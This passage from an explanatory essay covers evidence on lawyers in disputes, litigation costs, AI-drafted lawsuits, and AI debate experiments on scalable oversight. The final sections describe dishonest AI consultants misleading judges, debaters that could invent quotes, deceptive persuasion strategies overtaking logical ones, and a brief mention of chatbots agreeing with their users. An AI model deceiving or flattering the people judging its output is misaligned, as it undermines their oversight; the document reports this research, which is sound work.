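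In 2017, New York City began giving free lawyers to low-income tenants facing eviction, starting in some postcodes before others. Michael Cassidy and Janet Currie used this staggered rollout to compare tenants. They found that those who gained a lawyer were less likely to face a judgment for eviction and owed smaller sums when they lost. The city did not choose the postcodes at random. Still, the comparison is more convincing than one between tenants who looked for a lawyer and tenants who didn't, because tenants could not easily choose their postcode.

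All of these studies changed the lawyer on only one side. None randomly assigned lawyers to both sides, so none can separate the effect of a more even match from the effect of better arguments overall.

### When both sides hire a lawyer

The best-known evidence on cases where both sides have lawyers comes from wage disputes. In *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl asked whether each party hires a lawyer to gain an advantage that disappears once the other does the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off when both act selfishly than when neither does.

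In their model, a lawyer costs x and moves the expected award by a in the client's favour. If only the union hires one, it gains a − x and the employer loses a. If both hire lawyers, the expected award is the same as if neither had, and each side is worse off by x. As long as a is greater than x, each side does better by hiring a lawyer, whatever the other side does. Researchers can test for the dilemma by measuring a for each party and comparing it with the fee.

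In New Jersey from 1978 to 1995, police officers and firefighters who could not agree on a pay rise with their town went by default to final-offer arbitration. Each side named a figure, and the arbitrator had to choose one of the two. Ashenfelter and colleagues collected 814 of these cases in which they knew who had a lawyer.

| Who had a lawyer | Cases | Employer won |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 61 | 41% |
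| Union only | 253 | 19% |
| Employer only | 79 | 71% |
| Both sides | 421 | 45% |

A lawyer on only one side made a very large difference to the outcome. When both sides had lawyers, the employer won about as often as when neither did.

These percentages could be misleading if lawyers persuade their clients to make more reasonable offers, since a reasonable offer is more likely to win. Ashenfelter and colleagues checked this in the 620 cases for which they knew the offers. They assumed that the arbitrator has a fair pay rise in mind and picks the closer offer. If the town offers 4% and the union asks for 6%, for example, an arbitrator who thinks 4.5% is fair will choose the town's offer. For the same pair of offers, having a lawyer improved either party's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. An employer's lawyer had the same effect as lowering the rise the arbitrator thinks fair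 by 2.5 percentage points, and a union's lawyer had the same effect as raising it by 2.1.

The fees were small by comparison. A lawyer cost a union about $5,000 per case and an employer up to $15,000, while a permanent rise of 1% was worth at least $2,000 for each officer. For a force of 20 officers, hiring a lawyer would therefore bring the union about $85,000 if the employer had none. Either side would lose more by being the only one without a lawyer than it would spend on hiring one. If both hired one, the two effects almost cancelled out, and together they spent up to $20,000.

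They seem to have learned this gradually. Both sides had lawyers in 30% of cases in 1978 and in 67% from 1990 to 1995. Employers going to arbitration for the first time had a lawyer 57% of the time, compared with 68% for those with at least four earlier cases. The unions used lawyers more from the start, which may be why employers won only 39% of cases overall. Employers won more often in years when they closed some of this gap.

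Lawyers may have been useful in the early years by correcting their clients' overconfidence. Between 1978 and 1983, employers with a lawyer made offers about 0.6 percentage points closer to the union's. This effect vanished after 1983.

Ashenfelter and colleagues found a similar pattern in other researchers' data on three more kinds of dispute. The table gives the outcome for the party named in each row.

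| Dispute | Neither has a lawyer | Only this party | Only the opponent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed workers: union wins | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
| Civil claims in Pittsburgh: share of claim awarded to plaintiff | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |
| Child custody in California: mother gets custody | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% |

The Pittsburgh figures do not quite make a prisoner's dilemma, because only the defendant has a reason to hire a lawyer first. If neither side has a lawyer, the plaintiff gets 60% of the claim. A plaintiff who hires one against a defendant without a lawyer would keep only 55%, assuming the lawyer takes a third of the award. But a defendant who hires one can cut the award from 60% to 24%, and the plaintiff then has to hire one as well to make up some of the loss. The plaintiff ends up with about 43% of the claim, and the defendant pays 65% plus a fee, so both are worse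 off than they would have been without lawyers.

The custody figures are harder to interpret because nearly all the mothers wanted custody, but some of the fathers may not have. A father who hires a lawyer probably wants custody, so part of the lawyer's apparent effect may be due to the father's wishes.

The contest formula that multiplies a side's odds according to its advantage in argument fits these numbers surprisingly well. In New Jersey, a lawyer on the employer's side alone multiplied the employer's odds by about 3.5, and a lawyer on the union's side alone divided them by about 3. Applying both changes to the starting figure of 41% gives 45%, which was the actual result when both sides had lawyers. The same calculation gives 66% for both the dismissed workers and the mothers, and the actual figure was 65% for each. So on average, matched advocates roughly cancelled each other out in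 these disputes.

### Winning as often and being right as often

Ashenfelter and colleagues acknowledge that their data have limits, because the parties chose whether to hire a lawyer and a lawyer may have turned down weak cases. They think this is less of a problem for wage disputes than for custody or dismissal cases, because a union with a weak case for an 8% raise can always ask for 5%. They also cite randomised trials as evidence that lawyers help, including the Massachusetts unemployment trial. They describe that trial as finding a modest improvement, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

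The comparison between no lawyers and two lawyers is also imprecise, because only 61 cases had no lawyers. If the cases are independent, the employer's true win rate could be anywhere from 9 percentage points lower to 17 points higher with lawyers on both sides than with none.

Even a perfectly measured difference of zero in win rates would not show whether accuracy had changed. Suppose the employer deserves to win 40 of 100 disputes. Without lawyers, the arbitrator might choose the employer in 28 of those 40 and, by mistake, in 12 of the other 60. The employer wins 40 times and the arbitrator is right 76 times. With good lawyers on both sides, the arbitrator might choose the employer in 36 of the 40 and in only 4 of the 60. The employer still wins 40 times, but the arbitrator is now right 92 times. The win rate stays the same because mistakes for and against the employer cancel out in both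 cases, and it could also stay the same if accuracy fell.

Ashenfelter and colleagues mention one possible benefit. If lawyers on both sides bring in more information or work to keep a biased arbitrator from being chosen, awards may vary less from case to case even though the average stays the same. They did not measure whether this happened.

It is unclear what accuracy means in a wage dispute. Whether a town's firefighters deserve 4% or 6% depends largely on what the arbitrator considers fair, whereas there is a true answer to whether a man shot somebody. In the New Jersey data, two lawyers cost more than none and left the average result about the same. This is not evidence that Fuller and Freedman were wrong about facts, because the disputes were mostly not about facts.

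### Disputes that never reach a judge

Win rates also leave out the many disputes that settle. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that parties settle when they can both predict the result, so trials consist mainly of close cases. In the simplest version of their theory, plaintiffs win about half the time at trial regardless of the legal standard or how good the judge is.

This can make good lawyers look useless or harmful. Suppose there are 80 clear disputes and 20 close ones, and a judge who is right in 95% of clear cases and 60% of close ones. Two experienced lawyers settle all the clear disputes in line with the merits, so the judge hears only the close ones and is right 60% of the time. Without lawyers, overconfident parties take half the clear disputes to court along with all the close ones. The judge then decides 60 cases and gets 50 right, or 83%. The judge is equally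 good in both situations, and the settlements with lawyers were all correct, but a researcher who looked only at judgments would conclude that lawyers had made the court less accurate.

A win rate near 50% between matched lawyers is poor evidence for Tullock's view of trials as a lottery, since the easier cases may have already settled, leaving only close ones for trial.

Some of the randomised evidence avoids this problem. The Massachusetts unemployment appeals could not settle, so nearly all that were not withdrawn went to a hearing. Anderson and Heaton counted guilty pleas as well as trial verdicts, and followed defendants from the first assignment onwards. But they could not tell whether public defenders were better at trials or at negotiating pleas. Lawyers and clients decide together which cases go to trial, and after that the cases are no longer comparable.

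### When similar defendants get different verdicts

None of these studies had an independent record of the truth to check the decisions against. The closest check in the unemployment trial was a further appeal. About 35 of the 207 cases went beyond the first judge, and all but one of the roughly 32 final decisions confirmed the first judge's ruling. The decisions were therefore stable, but a higher court that reads the same evidence can repeat the same mistake.

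Random assignment still provides some evidence about accuracy, even without a record of who was guilty. The rotation in Philadelphia should have given both groups of defendants about the same share of people guilty of murder. If courts convict 56% of the appointed lawyers' clients and 45% of the public defenders' clients, they cannot be right about everybody. If 56% of each group were guilty, at least 11 in every 100 of the public defenders' clients wrongly escaped a murder conviction. If 45% were guilty, at least 11 in every 100 of the appointed lawyers' clients were wrongly convicted of murder. For any figure in between, courts made mistakes in both groups, and the two error rates add up to at least 11 percentage points.

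This calculation uses the less certain of Anderson and Heaton's two main estimates. The effect on life sentences is larger and better established, but a sentence can't be true or false the way a verdict can. A city could remove either difference between the groups by giving everybody an underpaid lawyer with no investigator, but that would not necessarily remove the mistakes.

The better-prepared lawyers may also have made the verdicts more accurate. Judges and lawyers whom Anderson and Heaton interviewed mostly attributed the gap to preparation, saying that the appointed lawyers had less time, money and help. A defence lawyer who never looks for a witness cannot correct a mistake in the prosecution's case, and in the disclosure models that is exactly when an uneven match misleads the judge. But better preparation also helps guilty defendants, who may get a lesser charge because their lawyer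 negotiates well. There is strong evidence that a mismatch changes outcomes, at least where the judge leaves most of the work to the parties. The evidence that an even match improves accuracy is weaker, because it depends on a judgment about which of two different results was the mistake.

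## Does cheaper argument lower or raise the cost of disputes?

Unlike most lawsuits, medical malpractice claims leave patient records that an outside doctor can use to check the result. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) used such records to measure how often the result was right and how much it cost to reach. They sampled 1,452 claims that five American insurers had closed between 1984 and 2004. Doctors spent just over an hour and a half on each file, deciding whether a medical error had injured the patient.

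The result matched the doctors' judgment in 73% of claims. Most of the mismatches went against patients. In 16% of claims, the patient received no payment despite an error, and in about 10% the patient was paid without one. An insurer that paid every claim would have matched the doctors' judgment about 62% of the time, though it would soon have attracted many more bad claims.

Lawyers, experts and courts took 54 cents for every dollar paid in compensation. These claims cost $449 million in total, of which patients kept about $244 million. The defence spent about $73 million, and the patients' lawyers took about $132 million at the usual fee of 35%. Claims that did involve an error accounted for 78% of the overhead, so eliminating baseless claims would have saved fairly little.

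Trials were much more expensive than settlements but no more accurate. Defending a claim cost an average of $112,968 if it went to trial and $42,015 if it did not. Trial verdicts agreed with the doctors about 70% of the time and out-of-court results about 73%, based on calculations from the published percentages. Patients with a valid claim won only 43% of their trials. The claims that reached trial may have been harder to decide, so these figures do not show that settling is the better method.

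The doctors' reviews were also imperfect. The doctors knew how each claim had ended, which may have biased their judgments towards that outcome. When a second doctor reviewed 148 of the files, the two agreed on whether there had been an error well above chance but far from always. They agreed least often about missed diagnoses. The reviewers were probably wrong about some of the 27% of claims counted as mismatches.

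Newer figures show similar legal bills. *Emergency Department and Urgent Care Medical Malpractice Claims 2001–15* covers 6,779 American claims. The defence spent an average of $55,260 on claims that settled and $111,446 on those it won at trial. *Trends and Developments in Medical Liability Claims in The Netherlands* reports that 74% of all the money spent on Dutch claims from 2007 to 2021 reached patients. The American share was about 54%, although the two studies may not count patients' legal fees in the same way.

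### What lawsuits cost relative to the stakes

Malpractice disputes are expensive. Hannaford-Agor, in *Benefits and Costs of Civil Justice Reform*, gives a median litigation cost of $122,140 for malpractice, compared with $90,575 for contract cases and $43,238 for car accidents.

The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, surveyed lawyers about federal civil cases that ended in the last quarter of 2008 (Lee and Willging 2009, *National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey*). Plaintiffs' lawyers reported median costs of $15,000 and a median stake of $160,000, while defendants' lawyers reported medians of $20,000 and $200,000. By this rough measure, each side spent about a tenth of what was at stake, and the two together spent about a fifth, compared with the half that Tullock's formula predicts. However, many of these cases ended long before a trial, and the most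 expensive ones cost far more than the median.

Lawyers tend to describe litigation as more expensive than this. In an American Bar Association (ABA) survey, 83% said that costs force parties to settle cases that should not settle on their merits. They also estimated that discovery, the stage at which each side can make the other hand over relevant documents and answer questions, makes up 70% of the costs of a typical case that ends without a trial. In the Federal Judicial Center's survey, plaintiffs' lawyers thought discovery should make up 33% of costs and defendants' lawyers thought 40%. When Lee and Willging asked about the case each lawyer had just finished, the median shares were only 20% and 27%. Answers about one particular case are probably more reliable than answers about cases in general, since people remember the worst ones.

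All of these figures predate AI that could draft legal documents, and nobody has properly updated the federal survey. The Bolch Judicial Institute's *National Case-Based Survey of Counsel Regarding Discovery, Electronic Discovery, Litigation Practices* (2019) repeated many of the questions but received only 91 replies, too few for any conclusions.

### When both sides' argument gets cheaper

In the basic contest model, cheaper argument saves neither side any money. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) predict a similar result in real courts, where if both parties adopt a tool that makes them more productive, each will do more and neither will be better off.

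Their precedent is the digitisation of discovery. Computers should have made it cheaper to find and hand over documents. But people also began to write and keep far more of them, and litigants used this to impose larger burdens on their opponents.

Discovery differs from the contest model because the side that asks for documents does not usually pay for the search. A lawyer can write "all emails about the supplier" in a minute, and the opponent may need a month to comply. Suppose a request costs $100 to write and $10,000 to answer. If AI cuts only the cost of writing, to $10, lawyers may send twice as many requests, which would save $80 on writing but add $10,000 to the cost of answering. If AI also cuts the cost of answering to $1,000 per request, the total falls from $10,100 to $2,020, even with twice as many requests. Whether cheaper argument saves money in discovery therefore depends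 a lot on whether reading and sorting documents also gets cheaper.

The federal survey weakens the precedent. Its cases ended in 2008, when email had been common in offices for years, yet discovery took a smaller share of the budget than the lawyers considered proper. Digital documents may have made large commercial cases much more expensive without doing the same to ordinary ones. A single survey cannot show whether discovery cost less in earlier years.

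Curl and colleagues describe two more obstacles to cheaper justice. Rules against practising law without a licence may keep people from using AI for legal help. Judges also cannot decide cases, and lawyers cannot understand contracts, faster than people can read and think.

### People who had no advocate

The argument about arms races depends on the assumption that both sides already have an advocate, but many people don't have one. A tenant who never files an answer can lose a good case by default, and a first competent page helps that tenant far more than a hundredth page helps a company.

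Stanford law professor Dan Ho told Focal News that AI could improve the complaints of people who would otherwise have little access to legal knowledge (*Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged*, 2026). Michael Scudder, a US federal appeals judge, has written that the technology offers "great promise" for access to justice, according to TechSpot.

AI narrows the gap between two sides if it helps the weaker one more. If the cost of a competent page falls by 90% for a tenant and by 50% for the landlord's lawyer, the tenant's cost relative to the lawyer's falls to a fifth of what it was. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, give a reason to expect AI to help laypeople more than lawyers, who could already produce adequate documents without it.

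Researchers plan to test some of this with the Los Angeles Superior Court. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) describes planned tests of AI checks for errors in eviction cases, referrals to legal help and redesigned court notices, all meant to help tenants without lawyers take part in their cases.

### AI-drafted complaints in federal court

Many more people have been going to federal court without a lawyer. Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases not brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer, but in the 2025 fiscal year 16.8% did. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number with lawyers on both sides stayed roughly constant. The growth was mostly in simpler kinds of case, such as civil rights and consumer credit. Patent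 and securities cases, which need sustained expertise, hardly changed.

Shah and Levy do not claim to prove that AI caused the rise, since everybody gained access to it at the same time and there is no comparison group. But they ran 200 complaints from each year through a commercial AI detector, which flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

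*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examines whether AI-drafted complaints succeed. The study scored 12,842 pro se complaints, meaning those by people without lawyers, on three features common in AI prose (sentences of similar length, words that AI models favour and a varied vocabulary) and flagged those with high combined scores. Among complaints written freely rather than on a court form, the flagged share rose by about 14 percentage points after the release of ChatGPT.

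The flagged complaints looked more professional but did worse. They had a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 in other complaints from the same period.

| Outcome of finished cases | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, where there was a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

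The difference in wins is small enough to be due to chance, because only 47 flagged cases ended in a clear judgment. The other two differences are less likely to be due to chance.

One explanation Cohen-Sasson suggests is that AI may be better at adding citations than at describing the facts that make a claim plausible, which federal judges look for at this stage. Another is that cheaper drafting may encourage people to bring weaker cases, especially if a chatbot agrees with whatever its user believes. A few habitual litigants are unlikely to explain the pattern, because 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the others.

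None of this shows that AI made anybody's case worse. Without it, the same person might have written an even weaker complaint or filed nothing. The method also detects only visible AI prose, so it would probably miss a complaint by someone who used a chatbot to understand the law but wrote in their own words. And many recent cases are still open, so the comparison leaves out those that last longest, which may include the better ones.

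Shah and Levy found little change in how these cases ended. Among cases that finished within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards. This small change is compatible with a larger effect on some complaints, because if 14% of them are 7.5 points more likely to end in dismissal, the overall rate rises by only about one point. If the success rate held steady as cases increased, more plaintiffs would succeed in total, which is some benefit even if AI improves nobody's odds.

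### How much of the rise is AI?

Estimates of AI use depend heavily on the detector. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026, describes a study of complaints in four state courts. One detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, depending on its settings.

Stanford researchers calibrated their method on filings that almost certainly involved AI, because judges had found invented citations in them. They then estimated how many complaints looked more like those filings than like ones from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara, the estimated share rose from nearly zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. The figure excludes debt-collection cases, as KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) notes.

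Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises Shah and Levy for relying on a detector at all. It cites research in which detectors wrongly flagged writing by non-native English speakers and missed paraphrased AI text. False flags are probably a small problem here, because the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT. Missed AI text would make the true share higher than 18%.

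AI cannot explain every increase in lawsuits. According to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*, civil cases in American state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mainly because of contract disputes. Court researchers did not know whether AI was responsible. The detector flagged only 1% of the federal complaints in 2023, and if state complaints were similar, AI drafting would account for very little of the rise.

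### Matched contests or one-sided adoption

The prediction that cheaper argument cancels out holds only if both opponents use it. Shah and Levy call the increase in activity "symmetric, not one-sided", but they are comparing cases where someone had no lawyer with cases where both sides had lawyers. The number of entries in the court's record during the first 180 days rose by 38% in the first group, from 16.9 to 23.3, and by 23% in the second, from 18.2 to 22.5. The entries include motions, replies and the judge's own orders, so the totals don't show which side became more active.

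The Stanford figures don't settle this either, because they cover only plaintiffs' complaints and not what defendants filed in reply. Focal News reports that in Santa Clara, 72% of complaints by people without lawyers showed signs of AI in 2026, up from 19% two years earlier. About a third of complaints by lawyers did.

The limited evidence suggests that the main new users of AI in court are plaintiffs without lawyers. In the federal data, the number of plaintiffs representing themselves nearly doubled, while the number of defendants doing so fell slightly. Stanford CIS found that filings with invented citations usually came from the plaintiff. Plaintiffs without lawyers often face companies or government agencies that already had them. At least at first, cheaper argument may be narrowing an existing gap between the sides more than it is escalating disputes between equals.

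That would still raise spending in many cases, since both sides in the contest model spend more when the result is less certain. Shah and Levy also warn that federal agencies may have to spend as much as before to answer lawsuits that are now cheap to bring. If agencies fall far enough behind, an individual could produce more argument than the government can handle, which would reverse the mismatch.

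### Spending, caseload and reading time

"The cost of disputes" can mean the parties' spending, the number of disputes, or the time a judge needs to read the arguments. Cheaper argument affects each differently.

Nobody has yet measured how AI has affected the parties' spending. Counting the entries in a court record is a poor substitute, because if a motion that once took a lawyer two days now takes two hours, twice as many motions could cost a quarter as much.

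The number of disputes depends on how many people find it worthwhile to start one. A person with a 20% chance of winning $10,000 loses $1,000 on average by filing a complaint that costs $3,000 to prepare. If AI cuts that cost to $500, the same person gains $1,500 on average, and someone with only a 6% chance would also gain. Some of the new plaintiffs have strong claims to small sums and others have weak claims, which were not worth filing at the old cost.

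When courts get more cases and each case is longer, the two increases multiply. The number of federal cases involving someone without a lawyer rose by 79%, and each produced 38% more entries. Together, these increases imply about 147% more entries, while Shah and Levy measured an increase of 158% per court. More of this growth came from additional cases than from additional activity in each one.

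The basic contest model leaves out the judge's reading time. The parties choose how much to write, but taxpayers and other people waiting for a hearing bear most of the burden of getting it read. Congress fixes the number of federal judges, and judiciary guidance bars them from drafting opinions with AI. Even so, cases are taking no longer than before. Judges may be working more or spending less time on each page.

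Less time per page could make decisions worse even if both sides add the same amount of material. In the earlier dispute, four relevant facts favor side A and two favor side B. If both advocates present all their facts, a judge who reads everything and counts the facts will always decide for A. Now suppose both sides double the length of their filings with irrelevant material, and the judge has time to read only half of the total. If each fact independently has a 50% chance of being read and the judge breaks ties by tossing a coin, the judge is right about 77% of the time.

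AI may also make filings quicker to read. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that Judge Braswell and many other judges find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, though these cases may add to the workload. A clear ten-page complaint can take less time to read than five confused handwritten pages. The judges' impressions are useful, but comparing hours spent per case before and after AI would give better evidence.

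### Making the loser pay

One way to discourage wasteful disputes is to make argument more expensive. In most American lawsuits each side pays its own lawyer, but in England the loser usually pays at least part of the winner's costs as well. The economists Amy Farmer and Paul Pecorino analysed the English rule as a contest in 1999. The rule tends to reduce the number of cases but often increases the spending in each.

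When the loser pays both sides' costs, there are fewer cases, because people with weak claims or weak defences expect to get the bill. The remaining cases become more expensive. Winning matters more because the loser's bill adds to the stake, and each extra hour of work seems cheaper to each side because its opponent may end up paying for it.

To see how large these effects can be in the basic contest model, suppose A sues B for $1 million and has the better case, with F = 0.7 and α = 0.5, and both can produce argument at the same low cost. The last column gives B's average cost of fighting the case, including any damages.

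| Share of winner's costs the loser pays | A's chance of winning | Total spending | Average cost to B of fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | $210,000 | $805,000 |
| Half | 73% | $310,000 | $910,000 |
| Three quarters | 76% | $422,000 | $1,042,000 |
| All | 84% | $1,000,000 | $1,690,000 |

B can always avoid the contest by paying the $1 million immediately. If each side pays its own costs, fighting is cheaper for B. If the loser pays everything, B does better to give in, and neither side spends anything on the contest. But if B fights anyway, perhaps because it is overconfident, the two sides together spend as much as the whole claim. If argument is more decisive (α of 1 or more), spending when the loser pays everything has no upper limit in this model.

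Unlike a change in the cost of argument, this rule also makes the result more accurate. The side with the better case is more likely to get its money back, so it spends more than its opponent.

Emanuela Carbonara, Francesco Parisi and Georg von Wangenheim later argued for limiting how much the loser has to pay. The table shows one possible advantage. With the limit at three quarters, B already has a reason to give in, but a case that goes ahead costs less than half as much as it would under the full rule. A limit of half is too low in this example, because spending goes up and B still fights.

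These calculations assume that both sides can pay. A plaintiff who has no savings and uses a free chatbot has little to lose under any of these rules, and few costs to claim back after a win. About a quarter of the freely written complaints in Cohen-Sasson's study came from people whose fees the court had waived. But a family that owns a house may decide not to risk it by suing, even if its claim is good.

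### Costs orders for AI-generated filings

Courts can also charge people for how they argue, regardless of who wins. Robert Buckland, a former British justice minister, called for this in September 2026 (So, *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation*, 2026). He said that having to pay a lawyer to write submissions used to limit how long-winded they were. A chatbot does not tire or recognise when an argument is not worth making.

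Buckland thinks English judges already have the power they need. Part 44 of the Civil Procedure Rules lets them order a party to pay costs for unreasonable conduct, and Buckland wants courts to make clear that this includes submitting AI-generated material. At the start of a case, the court would tell the parties to check their facts and citations, leave out repetition and keep documents in proportion to the dispute. Someone who wrongly believed a chatbot might only need an explanation, but someone who kept relying on a case after learning that it didn't exist could be ordered to pay costs.

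Compared with making every loser pay, this approach is less likely to deter people with honest but uncertain claims. It also charges directly for the wasted pages. But it can do little to deter a person who has no money, and it may be slow to change behaviour. Courts already penalise invented citations, and in early 2026 a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). By then the researcher Damien Charlotin had counted more than 1,200 cases worldwide in which courts had sanctioned people over AI errors, and the rate was still rising. AI use was rising too, so the penalties may still have prevented some errors.

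A judge can catch an invented citation by looking it up. An unnecessary argument is harder to penalise when it is real and relevant, because the judge has to read most of a forty-page filing to decide that it should have been ten.

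## Do judges decide better when both AI debaters are stronger?

Unlike a trial, an AI debate can be rerun with stronger advocates on both sides. Experimenters have two copies of one model argue a question before a judge, then repeat the debate with two copies of a stronger model. This makes both debaters stronger while keeping them evenly matched. Because the experimenters already know the right answer, they can also count how often the judge decides correctly, which most of the court studies could not do.

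Only a few experiments have made both debaters stronger. Most of the others keep the debaters the same and change the judge, the kind of question, or whether there is an opponent.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

From 2022 to 2024, most researchers used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories. The debaters can read the text, but the judge cannot.

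The first results were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) asked people who knew a text to write one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both arguments did not make other people more accurate. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments and again found no benefit.

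Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer debates between skilled people, most of them from New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, although the average debate showed them only 3.5% of the story. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy. More skilled experts therefore seemed to make debate better and consultancy worse, but the differences between GPT-4 and the humans were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 was also less persuasive when it argued for a wrong answer as a consultant. Judges were wrong in 13% of those cases, compared with 40% when the dishonest consultant was human.

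Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. In their main experiment, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds, with a limit of 900 words in total.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

To vary the debaters' level, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters out of four models. Some debaters wrote several drafts of each argument and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive. The debaters then played a tournament, which gave each of them an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. Each debater also got one rating for arguing the correct answer and another for arguing the wrong one. If d is the first rating minus the second, the expected accuracy of a judge who hears two copies of that debater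 is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An advantage of 100 points for the truth gives 64% accuracy, and 200 points gives 76%. This advantage, d, was larger for the more persuasive debaters, whereas in the basic contest model it would stay the same as both copies improved, because their arguments would cancel out. The judge was also more accurate with the more persuasive debaters when Khan and colleagues had copies of each debater argue new questions against each other. But judges did worse as consultants became more persuasive.

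This is the best evidence that evenly matched debaters lead judges to the truth more often as they improve. However, the trend is ambiguous among the strongest debaters, those at the level of GPT-4 (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*).

Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, by rewarding it for winning debates against itself, with a version of GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The fully trained debater beat the untrained one 82.5% of the time. The judge was four percentage points more accurate when two copies of the trained debater argued with each other than when two copies of the untrained one did. The gain is statistically significant, but it is small for such a large difference in skill.

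A later experiment improved the debaters' instructions without changing the model. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, began with 35 short debating strategies, such as using logical deduction, flattering the opponent or inventing data. Over 20 generations, they discarded the losing strategies and had a model write variations on the winners. In one run with a small model, strategies with higher ratings also produced more accurate judgments, with a correlation of 0.89. But this run used only ten questions, and its strategies included a group the experimenters had deliberately kept bad, which makes a high correlation easier to get. In another run, logical strategies led for most of the contest, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations.

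### Verified quotes

The judge could not read the story in any of these experiments, but in most of them the judge could see which quotes were real. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, a program compared each quote with the story and marked it as verified if the words matched. Debaters could still leave out passages that hurt their case, but they could not pass off an invented quote as real.

Debate is close to the situation Milgrom and Roberts modelled, in which opposed parties protect even a naive judge. If one debater leaves out an important passage, the other can quote it, but a consultant has no opponent to do so. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

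Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified quotes. They write that without such quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was correct.

The training experiment also suggests that evidence mattered more than refutation. After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. Arnesen and colleagues then removed parts of the debate to see which ones helped:

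- With one consultant, who might be arguing for either answer, the judge was right 68% of the time.
- When they combined the judge's separate verdicts on a consultant for each answer, accuracy rose to 72%.
- When the judge read both consultants side by side, it was 75%.
- In a full debate, in which the two sides could also answer each other, it was 77%.

Seven of the nine points came from hearing a case for each answer, and only two from letting the debaters respond. Judges were as accurate after one round, when neither debater could refute the other, as after two. Refutation did little here, although Irving and colleagues expected it to be what made debate work. The benefit looks more like the one Dewatripont and Tirole described, where each advocate has a reason to find the evidence for one side.

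Refutation may matter more for better debaters. In the human debates, a quarter of the judges' mistakes came when the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. The judges also thought the human debaters were much better than GPT-4 at engaging with their opponent's arguments.

### Judges who can see everything

The Google DeepMind paper *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested whether debate still helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers to 128 questions in each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the judge could not see an article that the debaters had read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model than they were.

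When judges could not see the article, they did better with debate than with consultancy or no help, except for Gemma 7B, the weakest model. Judges did even better when they could read the article themselves, but debate is still useful when there is too much to read.

On the text tasks with nothing hidden, debate beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over leaving the judge alone. The result depended on the judge:

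| Judge | Debate compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Less accurate |

The experimenters also compared five debaters of different strengths, using only opening arguments. Every debater did better when arguing for the truth. Stronger debaters made the judge modestly more accurate when an article was hidden from the judge. When nothing was hidden, stronger debaters made little difference to the judge's accuracy, and the advantage of arguing for the truth did not clearly grow with debater strength.

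In one comparison, the debaters' extra effort appeared to cancel out. The experimenters let each debater write four drafts of every argument and submit the most persuasive. This seemed to make a debater more likely to win, but when both debaters did it, the judge was not significantly more accurate.

However, overall accuracy can hide a useful effect of an opponent. In a variation called open debate, one debater argued for the answer it thought was right, and the other had to oppose it. A judge who heard both was slightly less likely to accept a correct answer than one who heard only the first debater, but much more likely to reject a wrong one. Suppose a model is right on 84 of 100 questions, and an opponent talks the judge out of accepting 4 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Accuracy is unchanged, but the judge has caught a quarter of the model's 16 mistakes, which matters if the model is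 trained on the verdicts.

### One critic may be enough

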